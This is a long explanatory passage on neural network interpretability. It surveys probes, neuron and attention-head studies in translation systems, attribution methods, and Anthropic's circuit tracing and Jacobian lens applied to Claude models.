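Even with a complete and accurate list of directions, a researcher might be unable to label some of them, because the network could be using concepts for which people have no word. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if necessary, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

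Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues asked whether people could learn concepts from it that were new to them. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only the directions that seemed novel when compared with human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

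The researchers had no names for these concepts, so they taught them through chess puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study a small, preliminary proof of concept. They had selected the concepts for being teachable, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts a person could learn.

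It is also hard to judge how much the grandmasters understood. *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves. But a player might learn to find AlphaZero's move without being able to say why it is good, as ride-hailing drivers learn to exploit a pricing algorithm they have never seen. That could be enough to win a game, but the physicist Mario Krenn wants more from science. He worries about a future in which computers solve physics problems by methods no physicist understands. Physics also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

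### Does distributed mean opaque?

One view is that being distributed does not make a network's computation hard to read, because people read distributed codes all the time. In binary, 5 is written as 101, and the 1 on the left also appears in 4, 6 and 7. Binary spreads each number over several digits and uses each digit for many numbers, but anyone who knows the code can read it. The three arrows are just as readable to somebody who knows their directions. Any interference affects the network as much as the reader, since later layers have only the same stored numbers to work with. On this view, a network is opaque only until somebody finds its code, which fits Humphreys's definition of opacity as relative to a person and a time.

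Alternatively, a large network may have no such code. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models contain a set of "true concepts", and Sharkey and colleagues note that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations, and a reader would still have to work out how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. Hinton and colleagues warned that even people who set every connection in a network by hand may be wrong to think they understand it, because its behaviour comes from the whole pattern of interactions.

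The evidence so far rules out the strongest form of either answer. The harmful-intent probe found a usable direction in a model that nobody can read as a whole, but no autoencoder has produced a complete and stable dictionary. Whether a partial reading is enough depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher who found a direction for fish in the Estonian translation network could check whether that direction was active when the network wrote "silver thread" without identifying any other direction.

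## What have researchers found inside neural translation systems?

Researchers were looking for readable structure in translation networks well before sparse autoencoders became common. They asked whether a network's activations encode the grammar of a sentence, whether single neurons or attention heads have recognisable functions, and which source words a translation depends on. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020. The networks studied were far smaller than today's, and some were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Studies of how large language models translate mostly came later.

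### Finding grammar with a probe

A linear probe, like the one that detected harmful requests, can also test for grammar. Belinkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to translate between English and several other languages, then froze the weights. They ran new sentences through the networks, recorded the vector at each word, and trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical label from it. The translation networks' training data did not include these labels.

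Such a probe needs something to compare it with, because anyone who guesses the most common label every time will often be right.

| What the probe had to predict | Language | Most common label (% correct) | Probe (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | German | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Full grammatical form, such as case and number | Czech | 70.4 | 85.2 |
| Full grammatical form | Russian | 74.8 | 87.7 |
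| Grammatical relation between two words | English | 67.1 | 93.4 |

Probes for relations of meaning, such as who does what to whom, scored more than 20 points above the baseline guess in both English and Czech.

The results also varied by layer. In networks with four layers, the first was best for the forms of words, while the third or fourth was usually best for relations between words. This difference between layers was greatest for words far apart in the sentence. In one test sentence, rebel groups "would not sign and insisted on changes". The probe on the first layer labelled this "and" as joining single words, while the probe on the fourth layer correctly labelled it as joining clauses. However, a probe that used all the layers did better on grammar than a probe on any one of them, so the information was partly concentrated in particular layers and partly spread across them.

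A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In "Le chien noir dort", the noun "chien" is masculine, and a probe might detect this from the noun's vector with perfect accuracy. But the English translation would be "The black dog sleeps" whatever the noun's gender, so the vector could contain this information without it affecting the output.

As a control, Belinkov and colleagues probed networks with random weights, which cannot translate. The first layer of these networks still gave better predictions of grammatical relations than its input word vectors, because the layer mixes in some context. In the higher layers the random networks did much worse, while the trained ones kept improving. Training on translation mattered too, since a network that had only learned to copy English reached about 80 per cent at the fourth layer, against 88 per cent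 for translation networks. These controls show that the networks learned grammar while learning to translate, and possibly in order to translate. Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. To show that a network relies on a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the translation changes.

### Changing a verb's tense

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for the individual neurons that matter most. They trained eighteen recurrent networks, three for each of five target languages and three that copied English, and studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder. They expected the most important neurons to reappear in separately trained networks, so they ranked each neuron by how strongly its activations correlated with those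 of its closest match in any other network.

They checked the ranking by ablation on an English-to-Spanish network, measuring quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Setting the 50 top-ranked neurons to zero lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. They also ranked directions, each of which combines many neurons, and removing five of those lowered the score by about 15 points. Important information was evidently more concentrated in the directions than in the neurons.

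Some highly ranked neurons were easy to describe. A word's position in the sentence accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in one neuron's activation. Others responded to text inside brackets or to the names of months. One responded to numbers at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list, but not elsewhere, a pattern that researchers would have been unlikely to train a probe for.

In the English-to-Arabic network, one neuron tended to be positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published". It was also negative for "held", so it did not depend only on the ending "-ed". But it was weakly positive for the noun "videos", presumably because of the final "s".

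To change a translation, the researchers let the encoder process the English sentence and replaced a neuron's activation at one word with a value calculated from its averages for the two tenses. The decoder then continued as usual. With "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the French verb changed from "a appuyé" to "appuie", which is "supports". For English to Spanish they counted the successes:

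| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Singular or plural | 5 | 37% |
| Masculine or feminine | 5 | 21% |

The best setting for tense lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Larger changes could ruin the translation. As the researchers increased the activation of a neuron for number, the Spanish for "The interested parties" first became a correct singular, "La parte interesada", and then "Gran útil", which means roughly "great useful" but is still singular.

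Changing the neuron gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it shows that the decoder used the neuron's value. But the label "tense neuron" is incomplete, because in a third of cases or more, the change did not produce the intended tense. The network must have had other sources of information about tense. The researchers suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons, although changing more than five did not help.

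### Removing attention heads

Researchers have also looked for separate functions among a transformer's attention heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translated English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers, and only a few heads in each layer contributed much to the output.

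Many of these important heads had a function the researchers could describe. Positional heads gave their highest weight to the word just before or just after the current one at least 90 per cent of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words. In the English-to-Russian network trained on news, the best head for linking a verb to its object chose the right word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for always choosing the most common relative position. The best head for linking a noun to its adjective scored 74 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the same simple rule. English adjectives usually stand right beside their nouns, so a head like that may only be tracking position. One head in the first layer mostly pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

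To find out whether the other heads mattered, the researchers multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with the loss

L = (translation error) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

Here λ sets the penalty for each head kept, like the penalty for each extra rule in the search for an alternative to COMPAS. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 on news text, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. Pruning removed the heads with clear functions last.

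The encoder kept learning as it was pruned from 48 heads to ten, and the remaining heads changed. Some positional heads began to track grammar as well. The pruned encoder is therefore partly a new one, and the 38 removed heads may have been useful in the original. For this reason, the experiment does not quite support the encouraging conclusion that ten describable heads were responsible for nearly all of the original encoder's performance. The extra heads also seem to help during training, since networks that had only a few heads from the start translated worse than networks pruned to the same number.

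Later work has supported the finding that many heads are redundant, but has made it harder to assign each head a fixed role. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) cites an earlier study of a translation model in which the most important heads were much the same for different language pairs. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible reason why so many heads can be removed. In its simplified mathematical model, with modified forms of attention, the network needed roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data, so a network with eight heads and three features would have about five to spare. Nobody knows the equivalent number of features for a real language. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites recent experiments in which a head's effect depended on the context and on other heads, so a head that appears useless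 on one set of sentences may matter on another.

### Recovering a phrase table

Statistical systems had readable phrase tables, so in *Assessing the Bilingual Knowledge Learned by Neural Machine Translation Models*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to reconstruct one from a neural system. For each sentence pair in the training data, they gave the network the source sentence and the correct translation so far, and checked at every word whether the network's most probable next word was correct. They extracted phrase pairs with the standard statistical tools and discarded any pair containing a word the network had got wrong.

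Suppose the training data pairs "Le chien noir dort" with "The black dog sleeps". If the network predicts "The", "black" and "dog" correctly but then gives a higher probability to "is" than to "sleeps", this sentence adds the pair "chien noir" and "black dog" to the table, but not "dort" and "sleeps".

For English-to-German translation, the researchers compared transformers of three sizes. They also built an ordinary phrase-based system around each recovered table to see how good the table was.

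| Network | Weights | BLEU of the network | Phrase pairs recovered | BLEU of a phrase-based system with that table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 38 million | 25.45 | 7.7 million | 17.35 |
| Base | 98 million | 27.11 | 9.0 million | 17.90 |
| Big | 284 million | 28.40 | 9.2 million | 17.89 |

A table made from all the training data, without using a network, had 17.5 million pairs and scored 17.91. The base network's table did just as well with about half the pairs, so the pairs the network had not learned were mostly of little use. The tables were also fairly stable, with more than 85 per cent of the pairs the same across three networks that started from different random numbers.

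The tables can help explain what happens when engineers retrain a network. He and colleagues trained the base network further on transcribed talks, which nearly doubled its BLEU score on such talks, from 15.78 to 31.26. When they extracted a table from the original news data again, the new table had 2.6 million pairs, down from 9.0 million. An engineer could go through the missing pairs to see what the network had lost.

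But the tables leave out most of what makes neural translation better. The base network scored about 9 points higher than the phrase-based system that used its table. The big network was clearly better than the base network, but their tables were almost the same. He et al. suggest that larger networks get better at combining phrases, which a list of phrases cannot include.

The table is also not entirely the network's own. A separate alignment program matched German words to English ones, and the network always received the correct preceding German words. After "hoffe ich," ("I hope"), it might predict "dass" ("that") from the German alone. The table lists phrase pairs that the network can reproduce, but it doesn't show the steps by which the network produces them. Like Wiener's bank of white boxes, the table is a readable imitation, but it does not match the network very closely.

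### Does attention show where a word came from?

Users of a phrase-based system could see which source phrase had produced each phrase of the translation. A transformer's attention weights seem to offer this information only approximately. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the weights correlate with conventional word alignments but do not reproduce them faithfully.

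A word's attention weight doesn't by itself show how much the word matters, because the word's effect also depends on its value vector. Suppose the full stop has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of (0.1, 0), while "noir" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of (3, 1). The full stop contributes (0.08, 0) and "noir" contributes (0.6, 0.2), so "noir" has a much larger effect despite its smaller weight. The encoder has also already mixed the words together, so a high weight on the position of "noir" may not mean that the word itself mattered.

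Researchers have also debated whether attention weights explain a network's output in tasks other than translation. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. The attention weights often did not match other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same output, which makes it hard to call the original weights the reason for that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and that a trained model would not produce weights invented separately for each text. In their view, whether attention explains an output depends on what one expects of an explanation.

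Both sides have a point, but the reply is little help to a translator who wants to know why a word appeared. Attention weights accurately record one step in the computation. To use them to explain why the system chose the word, the translator would also need to know what the value vectors contained and what the later layers did with the result.

### Gradients, relevance and invented translations

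Attribution methods try to take the rest of the computation into account. They score each source word's influence on a given word of the translation.

The simplest attribution methods use the gradient, but this can miss an input's influence once it has levelled off. Suppose a score equals an input x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If x is 2, the gradient is 0, although the score would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradient on the way from a neutral input to the real one and multiplies the average by the distance between them. If the neutral input is 0, the average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the method attributes the whole score to the input.

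Layer-wise relevance propagation instead works backwards from the score of the chosen word. It divides the score among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer. If a neuron received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 75 and 25 per cent of its relevance. Voita and colleagues used this method to decide which attention heads were important. In its basic form, the method can give strange results when contributions cancel out. If the neuron received 3 and −2, the shares are 300 and −200 per cent.

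One practical use is to detect hallucinations, which are fluent translations with little or no basis in the source sentence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe a method called ALTI+ that traces, through all the layers, how much each new word depends on the source and how much on the translation already written. A translation that hardly depends on its source is suspicious. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) found that such scores detected hallucinations well, but that comparing the meanings of the source and the translation, which requires no access to the translation network, worked even better. Neither result explains the silver thread mistranslation. The Estonian network may have depended heavily on the name of the fish and misread it, in which case the source contribution would not have been low enough to reveal the mistake.

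### Which attributions can another network use?

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same translation, and there is no list of correct answers to check them against. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight methods by measuring how much each one's results helped a second network translate. They used two published translation networks as teachers and calculated attribution maps from them, which give every source word a weight for every word of the translation. They then trained new student networks to translate three languages into English, with 220,000 sentence pairs per language, and combined the maps with the students' attention scores. If a map captures how the source and the translation are connected, a student should translate better with it than without it.

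For German, a student without maps scored 25.8 BLEU. With maps from the smaller teacher, the best results were:

| Attribution method | Best BLEU, German to English |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 45.8 |
| Value zeroing (delete a word's value vector and measure the change) | 45.8 |
| Gradient times activation, at the encoder's last layer | 37.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 |
| GradientSHAP (gradients averaged over random starting points) | 29.1 |

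The researchers calculated the maps from the correct translation, so each map contained information about the answer. The scores therefore do not show that the students had become excellent translators, and only the differences between methods are informative. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0. Attention and value zeroing again came first when the students had to reproduce the teacher's translations instead of human ones, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

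This seems to support attention in part, but there are reasons to be cautious. The larger teacher's average attention was highest on the last token of the source sentence for every word it produced, as with the full stop in the example above. Its attention maps lowered the German score in three of the four ways of combining them, while value zeroing still raised it a great deal.

The test may also favour maps that suit the student. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to predict the maps. The better it predicted a method's three highest-weighted source words, the more that method tended to help students, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Maps made from attention may be easiest for a student to use because the student also computes with attention. The ranking shows which maps are useful to a transformer, but a map could be faithful to the teacher without helping a student.

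### How do language models translate?

A language model has no encoder reserved for the source sentence, so researchers first have to find the parts that matter for translation. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identified attention heads whose removal damages translation between Chinese and English, and grouped them by what they attend to. Source heads attend mainly to the words of the source sentence, and indicator heads to the words and symbols that define the task, such as "English" or a colon. Positional heads spread their attention evenly over the text. Removing these heads shows that they matter, but their names are based on attention patterns, which have the difficulties described above.

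*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) splits translation into two tasks: writing in the right language and keeping the meaning. Across three families of open models and 20 translation directions, the researchers found that a different small set of attention heads specialised in each task. When they switched off one set, the model mainly lost the corresponding ability.

They also made steering vectors for each task, which are vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Using these to change 1 per cent of the relevant heads was enough for the model to translate without an instruction about as well as it did with one. This intervention was much cleaner than the one Bau and colleagues made on the gender of Spanish words. The choice of output language seems to depend on few parts of the model, and researchers can say what those parts do. But researchers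 could not use this to explain why the model chose a particular word, because a head that helps to preserve meaning in general may be active for every sentence.

Many language models learn mainly from English text, so they might translate between other languages by way of English. Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this on the Llama 2 models in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They gave the models prompts that called for a single word, such as the Chinese for the French "fleur", and applied each model's final word-scoring step to the vectors in earlier layers. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" was often more probable than the Chinese word, which became the more probable of the two only near the final layer.

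This could mean that the model first translates into English, or that its middle layers represent the idea of a flower in a form that belongs to no language but is closest to the English word, because English dominated the training data. Wendler and colleagues preferred the second interpretation, and researchers at Anthropic later found features shared between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference would matter for words that English does not distinguish. French "tu" and "vous" both become "you", so a model that passed through the English word alone would have to guess between the German "du" and "Sie", while one that used a shared representation could keep the distinction.

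## How much of a large language model's computation can be traced?

Wendler and colleagues, who found "flower" in the middle layers of Llama 2, could read a word at each layer but could not see how the model got from one layer to the next. Explaining an output requires those connections too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method for tracing the connections behind a single output, and in 2026 they published a better way of reading words from the layers. Both methods have produced believable accounts of how models reached particular answers, but they leave most of the computation unexplained.

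### A readable stand-in for the neurons

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and their effects on each other. The main obstacle is the MLP layers, because most of their neurons are polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder can list the features in a vector, but it does not imitate the computation that produced the vector. The team therefore trained a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Like an autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features that people label afterwards.

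In the team's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 … ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists how active that layer's features are, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the gap between the approximation and the real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

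The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

When features replace the MLP layers completely, the result is a replacement model that people can partly interpret. For a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. This test was harder than one on ordinary text because the team excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with over 80 per cent confidence. The replacement for Haiku was less accurate, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

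A copy that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor guide to any particular output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the original's output. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

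### From features to a graph

Once the attention patterns are fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight covers all the direct routes between the two features, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Suppose a feature for "say a word meaning large" receives 1.5 from an antonym feature, 0.9 from a smallness feature, −0.2 from a feature for some other kind of word and 0.4 from an error node. Of the total of 2.6, a reader can trace 2.2 to other features, but the 0.4 from the error node is unexplained.

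Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the effects and convert the effects entering each node into shares that add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. If the antonym feature supplies half the input to "say a word meaning large", which supplies 60 per cent of the input to the word "large", that path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the antonym feature also supplies 10 per cent of the word's input directly, its total influence is 0.4.

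Removing the least influential nodes usually makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the amount it explains by about 20 per cent. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand and publish diagrams of the groups.

A graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

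### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one study they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for antonyms, which are active in many languages, activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the text, partly from its opening quotation mark, and helped the model produce the word for "large" in that language.

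The researchers changed each of these parts separately:

| Features removed | Features put in their place | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

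Features the researchers found with English prompts also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the languages share them. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and the researchers used six times the original strength. The experiment therefore shows what these features can do when amplified, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at their usual strength.

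The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three pruned graphs. To test whether the pattern was general, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

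This largely supports Wendler and colleagues' preferred interpretation, that the middle layers use a shared representation close to English. The largeness features still act more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it treats attention patterns as given. The antonym features seem to produce largeness by changing which positions the attention heads draw on. The graph shows that information moved from one position to another, but not why, so it does not show how the model turned "small" into "large", the central step of the task.

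### How often does a graph explain the output?

Lindsey and colleagues judge that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the text after "(B)" when that option is correct. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step also depended on attention. When a user asked in scrambled spelling for malicious software, Haiku refused, but the refusal could not be traced to the words that caused it because the graph contained almost nothing but error nodes for them.

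The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a label such as "say 'during'" covers a group of narrower features. The graphs also omit inactive features, although these can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model has no information about the person, it may invent an answer, partly because a feature for being unable to answer was inactive when it should have been active.

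Short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones. The team made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected copy and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

When a graph does work, it gives a partial decision rationale that nobody could have read from the weights. But a trained reader usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture for one output, and longer to test it. Lindsey and colleagues say that a graph showing nothing suspicious would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, since there is a good chance that the method missed the problem.

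### What is the model inclined to say?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which gives less information about each output but is much easier to apply. Wendler and colleagues' simpler readout works only to the extent that earlier layers use the same directions as the last layer. The Jacobian lens first converts the vector from an earlier layer into the last layer's terms.

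A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. If raising the first one by 0.01 at some layer raises the two numbers at the final layer by 0.02 and 0.01, the rates are 2 and 1, and these form the first column of the table. Changing the second number gives the second column. The rates differ from text to text, so the researchers average them over a thousand texts and over many positions:

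J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. E stands for the average. To read a vector, the researchers calculate

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the converted vector and W_U contains the final layer's weights for every word in the vocabulary.

In the example, let the second column of the table be 0 and 1, and let the vector be (1, 0.5). The conversion gives (2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5, 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = (2, 1.5). If the word weights are (1, 1) for "spider" and (1, −1) for "eight", the words' scores are 3.5 and 0.5. If we leave out the rescaling, softmax gives "spider" a probability of 0.95. Without the conversion, the scores would have been 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "spider" would have been 0.73.

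The lens measures which words a vector would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average over many texts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. A word with a high score may never appear in the output.

### Unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from 2025. They number its layers on a scale from 0 to 100. The lens gives mostly noise before about layer 38, often gives words that fit the task between there and about layer 92, and gives the next token in the last few layers. In the middle range, about 25 of the lens's word vectors are typically active at once. Together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, after subtracting what random vectors would explain.

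That small share can matter a great deal. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across fifty questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the new answer rank first in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

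In another test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers.

The other 90 per cent of the activity might also carry these steps. To check, the researchers found a vector for each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations over many prompts that implied it. They split this vector into a part made of the lens's word vectors, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part produced the new answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder produced it in 28 per cent. The figure for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped it from affecting the small part in later layers. For these questions, a part's share of the variance was a poor measure of its effect on the answer.

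The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the output from 大 (big) to 长 (long). This fits the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. But like the "flower" in Llama 2, it does not prove that the model goes through English words, because the lens can only express a vector in words from the vocabulary.

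### Taking the readable part away

To find out what depends on this content, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word vectors at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the model was about to produce, so that the removal would disrupt its intermediate steps but not its output. They then tested the model on fourteen kinds of task.

| Almost unaffected | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
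|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unspoken step |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summaries |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

The strongest version of the removal reduced accuracy almost to zero on a set of questions with unspoken steps. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the removed content. The table suggests, more narrowly, that the model can still recognise a fact among several options but is worse at producing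 one unaided.

A word in the lens's readout is not proof that the model is using it for the task at hand. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though the lens had found "Spanish" in that task too.

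The lens sometimes misses information that the model clearly has. Models that continue a text with fixed line lengths break the lines in about the right place, so they must keep some count of the characters. The lens found no numbers during this task, so it can't explain why a model broke a line where it did. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them for others changed the answer.

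### Limits of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens only approximately captures what they are looking for. It has one vector per token, so it can name a concept that takes several tokens only in pieces. Its output is a list that may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" but does not show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense. The researchers do not know whether the first third of the layers gives noisy readouts because it holds nothing the model could put into words or because the lens is too crude to find it. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the readable part of the computation.

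Anthropic invited responses from outside researchers and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory of the brain that inspired the study, consider the lens an important step towards interpreting language models. They think the figure of 25 active concepts is probably too high, because several words may describe one idea. People can usually hold three or four items in mind. Later tests supported their view. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readout at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

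They also point out that the directions carrying the readable content run through the same neurons as everything else, whereas their theory predicts specialised cells in the brain. The lens therefore reveals order in a distributed computation, but not a separate part of the network that a reader could examine in isolation.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reproduced the main findings, though the effects were often weaker. The multilingual exchanges worked, but the tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because the model is weaker or because the experiment had mistakes. On questions with an unspoken step, exchanging the final answer worked better than exchanging the step, so the results did not show that Qwen had reasoned in two stages.

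Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and his team also noticed that a few meaning roughly "what does this mean?" tended to appear in the lens's readout after ambiguous sentences. When the researchers suppressed these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise a pun. The lens would probably miss this in a model with a mostly English vocabulary. The result is preliminary, but it illustrates how much the readout depends on the model's vocabulary.

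Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and he puts the lens mainly in the first group. The lens can show that 21 came before 42, but not how the model doubled 21. Attribution graphs are meant to show how the variables connect, and they did so for some simple sums in Haiku. Nobody has combined the two methods into an account that covers most of a model's outputs.

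### More than one correct diagram?

More than one graph might pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions, and kept the networks small enough that a computer could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from possible algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the network, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it.

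The function "exactly one of A and B is true" shows how this can happen. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both descriptions give the same answer for all four possible inputs. Ashby's two machines also gave the same readings, but his experimenter could have told them apart by opening the boxes. An experimenter could similarly switch off whatever part of the network detects "both". If the first description is right, the network should then output "true" when A and B are both true. But Méloux and colleagues' tests of algorithms included interventions on the network's activations, and several algorithms still passed.

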